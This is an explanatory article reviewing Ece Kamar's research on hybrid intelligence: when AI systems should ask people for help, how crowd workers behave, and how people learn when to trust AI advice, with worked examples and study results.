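# Ece Kamar's research on hybrid intelligence and human-AI complementarity

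## The 2016 case for combining human and machine intelligence

Ece Kamar is a computer scientist who studies how people and AI systems can work together. She completed a doctorate at Harvard in 2010 with a thesis titled *Reasoning Effectively Under Uncertainty for Human-Computer Teamwork*, then joined Microsoft Research, where she now heads the AI Frontiers laboratory. She calls her subject hybrid intelligence, which means combining human and machine intelligence in one system to overcome the machine's shortcomings. Its promise depends on complementarity, meaning that people and machines differ in their strengths and errors in ways that could let a team outperform either one alone.

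Kamar set out the case in *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence* (2016), a short paper for the AI conference IJCAI. It relies heavily on crowdsourcing, in which many people online, paid or volunteer, each do small pieces of work. By 2016 a researcher could post a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such work, and have strangers transcribe audio or check data for a few cents apiece. On Zooniverse, volunteers did similar work for science, sorting galaxies by shape in one project and looking for signs of distant planets in another. A program could therefore get human help on demand even when no one was using it. Researchers could also use crowds to study human help cheaply.

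### The argument

Kamar observes that AI systems running without human help sometimes make mistakes or fail outright, and that in a task like driving such failures can kill people. She argues that human involvement can prevent many of these failures and that a system can also learn from the corrections. She notes that this is already taken for granted in medicine and driving. But human help takes time and money, and its quality and availability vary, partly with the person's state at the time. A system therefore cannot ask about everything and needs a way to decide when and how to ask.

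Few people in 2016 would have disputed the first premise or the third. The argument depends mostly on the second, which holds only where people tend to be right in the cases the machine gets wrong. The paper reviews earlier projects, and its main numerical evidence, from a galaxy-sorting system called CrowdSynth, concerns reducing human labour more than correcting a machine's errors.

Kamar put the point more strongly in an alumni profile for Harvard SEAS, saying that a system built to function alone "is not going to have any value for humans". The paper's argument requires only that some human help, in the right places, would improve a system enough to justify the help. This can be true even of a system that is already useful alone, such as a spam filter.

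### Four parts of a system that asks for help

A diagram in the paper divides the task of asking people for help into four parts. In a post office, for example, a program that reads handwritten addresses could send a picture of any envelope to a clerk.

The program first needs a model of its own abilities, which Kamar calls a self-assessment model. It might estimate a 60% chance that it has read a smudged postcode correctly, and a 99% chance for a typed one. It also needs a model of its human helpers that covers how often clerks read smudged postcodes correctly (say 95% of the time), what each reading costs (say 10 cents in wages), and whether anyone is on shift.

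The third part, optimization of access to humans, combines the two models. Asking about the smudged envelope raises the chance of a correct reading by 35 percentage points. If a misrouted letter costs $2, that improvement is worth 70 cents, so the program should ask. On the typed envelope, even a perfect clerk could add only one percentage point, worth 2 cents, so the program should not ask. The last part is the request itself, which the clerk must be able to understand and answer quickly.

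All of this depends on how accurately the program estimates its own reliability. If it wrongly estimates a 99% chance of reading smudged envelopes correctly, it will never send one to the clerk, no matter how good the clerk is or how careful the arithmetic is.

### What human helpers are like

Kamar points out that people, unlike computing hardware, do not come with a specification, so a good part of her paper reviews attempts to write one from studies of crowd workers.

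Some of the research concerns the wording and layout of the task. Two studies had crowd workers supply language for an existing spoken dialogue system, one to help it understand more ways of saying the same thing and the other to help it produce sentences. Both gave guidelines on the errors and biases that a task's design can create, rather than a template for all AI systems. In the post office example, a clerk who sees the program's guess next to the picture might well just accept it.

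A more awkward problem is that people can make the same mistakes. The usual remedy for careless workers is to ask several and take the majority answer, which works when their mistakes are independent. In *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015) examined Galaxy Zoo 2, where volunteers classify galaxies by shape. They found that the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the expert-derived answer on 23% of the galaxies. Certain image features, such as apparent size, misled nearly everyone, so adding more volunteers would not have helped.

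Their remedy was a statistical model that learns which kinds of image produce which kinds of mistake. It uses the volunteers' answers, 52 automatically measured features of each image, and expert answers for a training set. In one run on 1,000 galaxies, majority voting got 76% right on the test half and the model got 94%. Answering "disk" every time would have done nearly as well as majority voting, because 73% of the galaxies in the full data set were disks. The model needs expert answers to learn from, and the 94% came from a run in which every training galaxy had one. Still, this is a good example of a less familiar form of complementarity, in which a machine corrects people's errors.

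Pay also affects how people work. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) used a task from the volunteer project Planet Hunters, where people look at a graph of a star's brightness and mark the small dips that a passing planet would cause. They gave the task to 356 paid workers and included some graphs with simulated planets, for which the researchers knew the right answers. One group earned money per graph, another per minute and a third per mark.

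- Workers on per-minute pay spent about 35 seconds on a graph, and 71% of their marks hit a real dip.
- Workers on per-graph pay spent about 21 seconds, with 66% of marks correct, and they missed the most dips.
- Workers on per-mark pay made about 1.9 marks per graph, against 1.4 or fewer in the other groups, and 64% were correct.

Volunteers had reached 66% on the same graphs, but with a somewhat different interface, so the comparison is loose. Many of these workers said they stopped because they doubted the quality of their work, and part of their concern was that a rejected job would damage their record on the site. Economic theory predicts instead that workers will shirk when their pay doesn't depend on quality.

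### Keeping volunteers and training workers

Projects cannot use higher pay to keep volunteers, and most leave quickly. On Galaxy Zoo, over 30% of users classified fewer than ten galaxies. In *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing* (2016), Segal, Gal and colleagues, including Kamar, tried to intervene just before volunteers left. They trained a model on past behaviour to predict whether a volunteer would stop within five minutes, and showed a message when the predicted probability passed 50%.

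In the first experiment, more than 3,000 volunteers were randomly assigned to seven groups. One message told volunteers how helpful they had been, another pointed them to the community, and a third reassured them about mistakes. Each message went to one group at the predicted moment and to another at random moments, while a control group saw no message. Only the message about helpfulness worked, and only when shown at the predicted moment. Volunteers who saw it then made 19.6% more contributions than those who saw it at random times.

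The volunteers did not stay any longer after the message, which surprised the researchers, but they worked faster, at 26 seconds per galaxy against 33.5 in the control group. To check whether quality had fallen, Segal and colleagues compared both groups' answers with those of earlier volunteers and found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison would not detect mistakes that volunteers generally share, and the 2015 study had found many of these in the sister project. In a follow-up, *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation* (2018), Segal, Gal and colleagues weighed a message's long-term benefit against the risk of disrupting the volunteer's current work.

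Human helpers can also learn. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) tested this on web research questions that take several searches to answer. They assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of five conditions, including one with no training, and then gave everyone the same five test questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Training cost per worker | Finished all tasks |
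|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | $0 | 38% |
| Solving two extra questions | 54% | $2.43 | 19% |
| Solving two, then seeing an expert's solutions | 51% | $2.44 | 19% |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | $0.20 | 39% |
| Checking two solutions by other workers | 55% | $1.00 | 29% |

Reading expert solutions won on nearly every count, and it was the cheapest training as well. (The accuracy figures cover only workers who stayed to answer test questions, and dropout differed a lot between conditions, so small gaps in the table may not mean much.)

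But expert solutions require an expert, so Doroudi and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether workers could train each other. Workers had learned more from longer solutions, whether or not the answers were right. The researchers therefore gave some workers one short and one long peer solution to check. These workers got 59% right, the same as a new group reading expert solutions, while workers checking unfiltered peer solutions got 57%. The differences were not significant. The paper's stronger claim, that checking peer solutions can be more effective than reading expert examples, is based on 34 workers who happened to receive a medium and a long solution and scored 69%. The researchers identified this subgroup only afterwards, so the finding is promising but not established.

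### Asking for a teacher's attention

The crowd studies mostly treat human help as something paid for by the task. When a person teaches a learning machine, attention is the scarcer resource, because the teacher has to look at a situation before deciding whether to step in. Earlier work had shown that an attentive teacher greatly speeds up learning, but it assumed that the teacher was always watching.

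In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) split the decision about when to give advice between student and teacher. The student was a program learning the video game Pac-Man by trial and error, and the teacher was a second program that had already mastered it. Both estimated how much a position mattered, roughly the gap in expected score between the best move and the worst. The student signalled the teacher when its estimate passed a low threshold. The teacher then checked the position and gave advice only if its better-informed estimate passed a higher threshold and the student was about to choose the wrong move. After giving advice, the teacher kept monitoring the student until it no longer needed help.

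The division of labour makes sense because a beginning student is poor at judging which positions matter. The student flagged many unimportant positions, which the teacher could dismiss, but it also flagged most of the important ones. Students learned about as well as they did under constant supervision, and the teacher had to look at 64,711 positions instead of 72,382.

That is a modest saving of about 11%, and the teaching was spread over 140 games instead of 90. The saving was considerably larger when the student had practised longer beforehand. When the decision was left wholly to the student, the teacher had to attend to far fewer positions, under 6,400, but the student learned more slowly. No human teacher took part, so the experiment measured how often a teacher must look, but not how tiring or disruptive a person would find it.

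### From helpers to partners

Kamar sees both near-term and longer-term directions for this research. In the near term, people help at three stages: training, execution and evaluation. They already label training data. Crowds responding in real time could also help while a system runs, and large, varied groups could test it before anyone relies on it. In a post office, for example, clerks' past readings of addresses would train the program, a clerk on shift would handle smudged envelopes, and other clerks would check a sample of the sorted mail.

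In the longer term, Kamar proposes that people and machines work as partners. Her example is the semi-autonomous car, whose driver takes an active part in driving and does more than answer the car's requests. To be a partner, a machine must reason about how to support its teammate as well as about its own task. Kamar had studied formal models of teamwork in her thesis, and she returns to them here. She offers the idea as a direction for research, without an experiment to support it.

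The car also appears at the start of her paper as a case where human oversight is already accepted, since the driver is expected to watch the machine continuously and correct it when needed. One objection is that a person with nothing to do for an hour may not be watching when the car makes a mistake, and the driver has less to keep them alert as the car improves. Amir and colleagues, including Kamar, make a similar point in their own paper, where they say that constant monitoring tires people, removes much of the benefit of automation, and can be "simply unrealistic".

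Having the car alert the driver would help only in part. This still depends on the car's self-assessment, because it must first detect that it needs help. The driver then needs time to look up and understand the road, whereas the Pac-Man teacher answered instantly. A car that modelled its driver's attention, and slowed down when the driver looked away, would be closer to what Kamar means by a partner. It would also fit her third premise, that the quality of human help depends partly on the human's state. The objection is therefore strong against the arrangement carmakers had adopted but weaker against the one she proposes, which nobody had yet built.

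### Later use of the term

Other researchers soon adopted the term "hybrid intelligence", but not always in the same sense. In a survey of crowdsourcing research, Vaughan used it broadly for systems that extend what AI can do by keeping humans in the loop, and included work from as early as 2010.

In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) cite Kamar but use a stricter definition. The combination must achieve better results than human or machine could separately, and both must keep improving by learning from each other. Kamar requires only that human intelligence make up for a machine's shortcomings. The post office program would meet Kamar's definition if the clerk prevented some misrouted letters. To meet the stricter one, it would also have to outperform clerks working without it, and the clerks would have to learn something from the program.

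Their own showcase, the Go program AlphaGo from the AI company DeepMind, only partly fits the definition. The learning was mutual, since AlphaGo learned from human games and professionals later learned new moves from it, but AlphaGo played its matches alone.

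## How a machine decides when to ask a person

A system that draws on human help needs a query policy, a rule for deciding in each case whether to ask a person. The post office program asked a clerk whenever the expected improvement from the clerk's help was worth more than the clerk's wages. The expected improvement in a decision from one more piece of evidence is called the value of information.

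Suppose a machine has to answer a yes-or-no question, and a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The machine assigns a 70% probability to yes. It can ask a person who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the machine's. Asking subtracts 0.1 from the value of the answer.

If the machine doesn't ask, it answers yes, with an expected accuracy of 0.70. If it asks, there is a 66% chance that the person says yes, which raises the probability of yes to about 95%, and a 34% chance that the person says no, which makes the probability of no about 79%. Either way, the machine gives the person's answer, which is right 90% of the time, so expected accuracy rises to 0.90. Subtracting the cost of asking leaves 0.80, which is still more than 0.70, so the machine should ask.

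Now suppose the machine is 95% sure of yes. If the person says no, the machine's confidence drops to about 68%, which is still more than half, so it answers yes anyway. Since the person's answer cannot change the decision, asking has no benefit. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only when the machine is less than 80% sure.

This example keeps the 90% fixed, which favours the person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises most existing methods for making the same assumption, because real experts get tired as they work through more cases.

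The calculation also gets harder when the machine can ask several people. If it is 95% confident in yes, one answer can't change its decision, but two independent answers of no would lower that confidence to 19% and it would switch. Asking both people raises expected accuracy from 0.95 to about 0.98, which is worth doing if each answer costs only 0.01. But a machine that considered only the value of the next answer would never ask the first person.

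### CrowdSynth

Galaxy Zoo has this problem on a large scale because each volunteer's vote is weak evidence and the project collects dozens of votes per galaxy. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012) describes CrowdSynth, a system built to decide when to stop collecting votes.

CrowdSynth starts with 453 features of each galaxy's image, which machine-vision software had already extracted from a sky survey. An answer model combines these features with the volunteers' votes so far and those volunteers' track records to estimate the probability of each possible classification. One classification is "undecidable", for galaxies on which the crowd never agrees. A second model predicts how the next volunteer would vote. Kamar and colleagues trained both models on the project's logs, using about 628,000 galaxies.

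A planner then uses the two models to choose between hiring another worker and stopping with the most likely answer. (The paper says "hiring", but the workers were volunteers, and the researchers assigned a cost to each vote.) The planner estimates the value of hiring someone now and acting sensibly afterwards, subtracts the value of stopping now, and hires if the difference is positive.

Calculating that difference exactly is infeasible because the planner would have to evaluate every possible sequence of future votes, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. With six options per vote, ten volunteers can produce about 60 million sequences, and the average galaxy in the data had 44 votes. Looking only a few votes ahead doesn't work either, for the reason in the two-person example. For some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not have changed the system's answer.

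The researchers' solution was to sample 2,000 possible futures for a galaxy, using the vote model to make likely votes come up more often, and average over them. The better of their two versions picks the best stopping point in each future separately, as if the votes were known in advance, so it overestimates the value of hiring. The other version uses one stopping point for all futures and underestimates that value. The first version did better when votes were cheap because the second stopped too early.

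On 1,000 test galaxies, the optimistic version of the planner reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the available votes, and with 47% it matched the accuracy of a system that used every vote. But when votes were expensive, no version beat hiring nobody and relying on the image features. In a separate test with a fixed total budget, sending each new vote to the galaxy where it had the highest estimated value beat spreading votes at random.

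Kamar and colleagues tested the system by replaying votes that volunteers had already cast. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the crowd's final consensus, which required 80% agreement. So the 47% figure means that the system could predict the whole crowd's answer from about half of its votes. This saves real effort in a project that depends on volunteers. But the system also got credit for matching the crowd when the crowd was wrong. That may not matter much here, because experts agreed with the consensus rule in more than 90% of cases. However, Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz later found far more disagreement with simple majorities in Galaxy Zoo 2.

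### Training a model for the team

CrowdSynth trained its models to predict as accurately as they could by themselves, and its planner then used them unchanged. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) argued that this wastes some of a model's ability. If a person is going to handle certain cases anyway, the model's accuracy on those cases hardly matters, and training should focus on the others. They proposed training the model jointly with its query policy, which decides when to ask a person, to improve the combined performance of human and machine.

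The objective is team utility, the value of the team's decisions after subtracting the costs of mistakes and of human effort. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, let *m*(*x*) be the model's prediction, *h* the person's answer and *c* the cost of asking. The query policy *q*(*x*) is 1 if the system asks and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest version the team adopts the person's answer whenever it asks, so team utility is the average over all cases of

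*q*(*x*) · [*u*(*y*, *h*) − *c*] + (1 − *q*(*x*)) · *u*(*y*, *m*(*x*))

where *u* is the value of giving a particular answer when the truth is *y*.

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and a policy that jumps between 0 and 1 gives them little to go on, because a small adjustment usually changes no decision at all. During training, Wilder and colleagues therefore let *q*(*x*) take any value from 0 to 1 and minimised a combined loss:

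ℓ(*y*, *q*(*x*) · *h* + (1 − *q*(*x*)) · *m*(*x*)) + *c* · *q*(*x*)

The symbol ℓ stands for any standard measure of prediction error. The training procedure blends the person's answer with the model's prediction, penalises errors in the blend, and adds a separate penalty for relying on the person.

Suppose *q*(*x*) is 0.9 for some type of galaxy. The model's prediction is then only a tenth of the blend, so improving it barely reduces the loss. Training therefore focuses on cases where *q* is low. If people often get a certain type of case wrong, blending in their answers increases the loss, so *q* tends to fall for those cases and the model learns to specialise in them.

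After training, the system asks a person whenever *q* is greater than (1 − *q*) times the model's confidence in its best answer. With *q* at 0.45, it would ask if the model were 70% confident but not if it were 95% confident. The researchers also built a second version based on the value of information, using much the same calculation as in the worked example, and trained all its parts jointly.

### Galaxies and tissue slides

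Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with the older approach, which trains the model first and the query policy afterwards. Both systems could ask a person. In the galaxy test, the person's answer was one volunteer's logged vote, and the correct answer was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers. The other test used 127 slides of lymph node tissue from women with a history of breast cancer. A panel of pathologists had judged the slides under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time had supplied the correct diagnoses.

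The table shows how much joint training reduces total loss (errors plus the cost of asking) in the value-of-information version, averaged over a range of costs.

| Task | Model | Average reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% |
| Slides | One layer | 4.5% |
| Slides | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% |
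| Slides | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% |

The effect of joint training was also clearest on the slides. Using two features of the images, the researchers identified a region with just 10% of the slides but over 68% of the pathologists' errors. The ordinary model had an error rate of 0.29 there, and joint training reduced it to zero. In exchange, the model got worse in another region, where the pathologists were almost always right, which is the division of labour the method aims for.

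This result is less impressive than it sounds. Ten percent of 127 slides is about 13, so an error rate of 0.29 amounts to roughly four slides. Total loss fell by only 2%. With so few slides, many of the differences between the value-of-information models were not statistically significant, whereas the galaxy results were.

The table shows that the gains shrank as the models grew. Wilder and colleagues' explanation is that a small model can't learn everything, so it matters a lot whether its training prioritizes what helps the team. This matters less for a larger model, which can learn more. Joint training helped more when some errors were worse than others. When a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, the average gain for the largest slide model rose from almost nothing to 1.7%.

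Extrapolating from the table suggests that joint training would do little for today's vastly larger models on tasks they can nearly master, though it might still help where even a large model makes many mistakes. Because both systems in the table ask people for help, the comparison doesn't show whether asking is still worthwhile for strong models, which would need a separate test.

### Asking people when the model is strong

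At least one study has produced a good positive result. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%.

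The researchers then used human answers for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower and kept the AI's answers for the rest. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so using the human answers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is complementary performance, meaning that the team does better than either the human or the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it did well on these same sentences, which inflates the result a little, but the team also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds.

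Medicine has a much larger test of a machine deciding how much human attention a case should get. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms and less reading for the radiologists. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76).

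These are excellent results for a query policy in real use, although the trial can't separate the policy's effect from that of the help with detection. The team beat the radiologists, but the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the team also beat the AI.

Sometimes a machine needs to ask because only the person has the information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI studied this situation with AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. They removed or muddled three to five essential details in each programming or database task, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. An agent could get these details by asking and could almost never succeed without them.

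On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 91% when it had all the information from the start and on 39% when it had to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. The value of information was very high, but the agents often failed to notice that anything was missing and guessed. Both models now have successors, and Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions and complete more tasks. The "human" in their benchmark was a language model that gave stored answers, so the benchmark doesn't capture what answering the questions is like for a person.

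### Differences that nobody can predict

A query policy can exploit differences between human and machine errors only if it can predict which of the two is more likely to be right. In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), including Kamar, found a case where such predictions failed.

Tan and colleagues used data on 1,000 criminal defendants in the United States. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had rated each defendant's chance of reoffending within two years. In an earlier study by Dressel and Farid, 20 Mechanical Turk workers had also made a prediction for each defendant from a few facts, such as age, current charge and number of previous offences. Tan and colleagues combined the workers' predictions into a human score, then compared both scores with whether the defendants reoffended.

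| Who was right | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS | 16.2% |
| Only the humans | 15.9% |
| Neither | 18.9% |

Each score was right about 65% of the time. Someone who always knew which score to believe would have been right on 81.1% of defendants, so it seemed that choosing well between them could improve accuracy a lot. The researchers trained a range of hybrid models on the roughly one-third of defendants for whom the scores disagreed.

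They measured success with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended than to a randomly chosen one who didn't. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The best hybrid scored 0.60, and a model with the same facts and the human score, but without COMPAS, scored 0.59. The margin of error was about 0.07, so COMPAS added nothing detectable.

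The reason seems to be that people and COMPAS relied mainly on the same two facts, age and previous offences. Among the disputed cases, the defendants COMPAS classified correctly looked much like those it misclassified. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that a more accurate AI may add little to an expert's decision if it has only got better at using information the expert already has.

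A figure like 81.1% can easily mislead. If two people guess the results of coin tosses, each is right half the time, and at least one of them is right on 75% of the tosses. Always choosing the correct guess when they disagree would therefore add 25 percentage points, but nobody can do that. Some of the disagreement between COMPAS and the workers may well have been luck of this kind. Complementarity is useful only if someone can predict how the errors will differ.

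Tan and colleagues limit their conclusion to this data set. The workers had no legal experience and saw far less information than a judge would. The data on who reoffended also came from official records, which miss crimes that the police never discover. A judge with more information might have made errors that were easier to tell apart from the machine's.

The same difficulty has since appeared with much stronger models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested 3,957 questions on subjects such as deception by AI systems and unsafe actions by agents. Groups of three human raters got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. Choosing the correct source whenever either was right would have given 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best-performing choice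 rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human or AI source alone. The researchers had deliberately picked tasks on which models did poorly, which partly explains the room for improvement but not why the choice rules failed to achieve it.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a human-AI team scored 69.3% and AI alone scored 68.9%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence predicted its mistakes no better than chance (AUC of about 0.5).

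Rishub Jain led both of these studies and the successful one on fact-checking, so a difference in outlook is unlikely to explain why the results differ. In the fact-checking study, low confidence was a good sign that the AI would do poorly, and people's accuracy fell much less on the same sentences. A query policy could therefore use the AI's confidence alone to find the cases where people were better, which was not possible on most of the later tasks.

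## How a person decides when to trust the machine's advice

In many AI systems used in medicine, lending and criminal justice, the AI makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. This is called AI-advised decision making. The person has to judge, case by case, whether to accept the recommendation or override it. Gagan Bansal of the University of Washington led a series of papers on this problem that Kamar co-authored.

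In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use "error boundary" for the division between the cases an AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, and "mental model" for a person's idea of when the AI will be right or wrong. Suppose a hospital's AI predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and it fails on older patients with high blood pressure. A doctor who has noticed this can override it for those patients and accept its advice for the rest. A doctor who distrusts it for all older patients will reject good advice, and one who hasn't noticed the pattern will accept its mistakes.

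### Learning where the machine fails

To study how people form mental models, the researchers used a game called CAJA. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether objects passing along an assembly line were defective. An AI named Marvin recommended an answer. Workers could accept it or press a "compute" button that always produced the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

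The game set the right answers at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defective object. Workers could only earn money by learning where the AI adviser Marvin failed, for example on small circles. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money by trusting it on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

Bansal and colleagues had 25 workers in each condition and found that teams scored higher when one rule described Marvin's errors (such as red squares) than when two did (such as red squares and small circles). Scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible rules to consider.

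The randomness of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule, and never on others, workers still improved with practice. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half. That condition was harder to learn and also less rewarding, because accepting Marvin's advice on those other objects earned only 1 cent on average (85% of 4 cents minus 15% of 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed on them.

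The paper recommends building AI systems whose errors follow simple, reliable rules, even if this makes the systems slightly less accurate. The game's results support this, but they probably make the rules look easier to learn than they are, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam. Some of those workers may have been honest but never found the rule.

### Updates that introduce new errors

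A good mental model of an AI can go out of date when developers improve the system. Suppose an AI is wrong about 50 patients in every 1,000, and a doctor who knows where it tends to fail catches 40 of those errors, so the team makes 10 mistakes. An update then reduces the AI's errors to 20, but they all involve patients for whom the doctor has learned to trust it. If she catches none of them, the team's mistakes rise from 10 to 20 even though the AI is more accurate.

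In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) and a shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues used CAJA to test this. The game lasted 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, so Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. For others it introduced errors on objects where Marvin had been reliable, and these workers scored lower than workers whose Marvin never improved. Updates without new errors raised scores. Workers gradually adjusted to the new errors, so a longer game might have shown a smaller loss.

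The researchers measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%.

The 40% figure is odd because a new model that gets wrong 60% of the cases the old one got right can be more accurate overall only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. The study measured improvement with the AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks cases by risk, so some models with a higher AUC may have given less accurate yes-or-no answers.

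Their remedy is to penalise new errors during retraining. If *L* is the ordinary measure of prediction error, the new model minimises

*L* + *w* · *D*

where *D* equals *L* on cases the old model got right and zero on all others. With *w* set to 2, an error on a case the old model got right costs three times as much as an error on a case it got wrong. Raising *w* improved compatibility at little cost to performance at first, and at a larger cost later. Developers can therefore avoid some disruption quite cheaply, but not all of it.

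### When accepting is worthwhile

Many AI systems report how confident they are in each recommendation, which people can consider alongside their own experience when deciding whether to trust it. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) work out how high that confidence needs to be for a person to accept the recommendation. In their model, the person either accepts it unchecked or ignores it and solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake loses β points, and solving the case alone subtracts λ points for time and effort.

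| | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 1 | −β |
| Solve the case | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let *p* be the AI's confidence, taken as its true chance of being right, and *a* the person's chance of being right alone. Accepting is at least as good as solving when

*p* − (1 − *p*)β ≥ *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ

Adding β to both sides gives (1 + β)*p* ≥ (1 + β)*a* − λ, and dividing by 1 + β gives the threshold:

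*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who is right 90% of the time, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. This person should accept advice that is 70% likely to be right, because the extra accuracy from solving the case isn't worth the effort. If the penalty for a mistake were 4 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.8. The formula also fits the CAJA game: with 4 cents as the unit, *a* is 1, β is 4 and λ is 1, so workers should accept advice only where Marvin is right at least 80% of the time.

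In this model, the AI's accuracy matters only when the person accepts its advice. The argument for joint training therefore applies here too, except that the person now decides who handles each case. The researchers trained models directly for team utility and compared them with models trained in the usual way.

Measured utility, the payoff from a model's actual right and wrong answers, fell on all four real data sets, for both linear models and neural networks. On MIMIC, a set of hospital records used here to predict deaths, a linear model gained 0.066 in expected team utility but lost 0.035 in measured utility.

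The two measures can diverge because expected utility depends on the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With β = 1, a correct recommendation that the person accepts scores 0.6 if the model is 80% confident and 0.98 if it is 99% confident, but the measured utility is 1 in both cases. Training can therefore raise expected utility without improving any decision.

On the credit-risk and reoffending data, the retrained models all produced a team utility of 0.500. The simulated person was always right but lost 0.5 in utility for each case they solved, so they would also score 0.500 with no AI. Apparently the models' confidence had fallen so low that the person solved every case.

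The theoretical point still holds, and both measures improved on one artificial data set built to illustrate it. But the experiments did not produce a training method that reliably helps on real data. They also used a simulated person instead of human participants, and that simulated person always accepted the AI's confidence as accurate.

### Explanations

An explanation might help people notice when a recommendation is wrong. Several earlier studies found that explained advice made people more accurate, but in nearly all of them the AI alone would have done better than people working with it. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, people working with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%.

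Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations with an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. They recruited 1,626 workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people worked in each condition. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the AI. After each item, everyone learned whether they had been right.

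On beer reviews, the AI alone scored 0.84, people alone scored 0.82, and the team scored 0.89 without explanations. Teams also showed this complementary performance, doing better than either the AI or people alone, on the other two tasks. With explanations, the team's score on beer reviews was 0.88, which was not a significant difference. Replacing the AI's explanations with ones chosen by a human expert didn't significantly help either.

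Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, this improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help people catch the AI's errors, possibly because most of them were easy to spot.

The researchers also tried showing people reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People followed those low-confidence recommendations less often, but the human-AI team was no more accurate, since doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can then find the right answer.

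The team succeeded on beer reviews partly because of the study's design. The researchers chose 50 unambiguous reviews on which the AI would score 84%, close to human accuracy, and paid a bonus to workers who scored above 90%. The study is good evidence that a person and an AI of similar accuracy can do better together than either does alone, but in real teams their accuracy often differs more.

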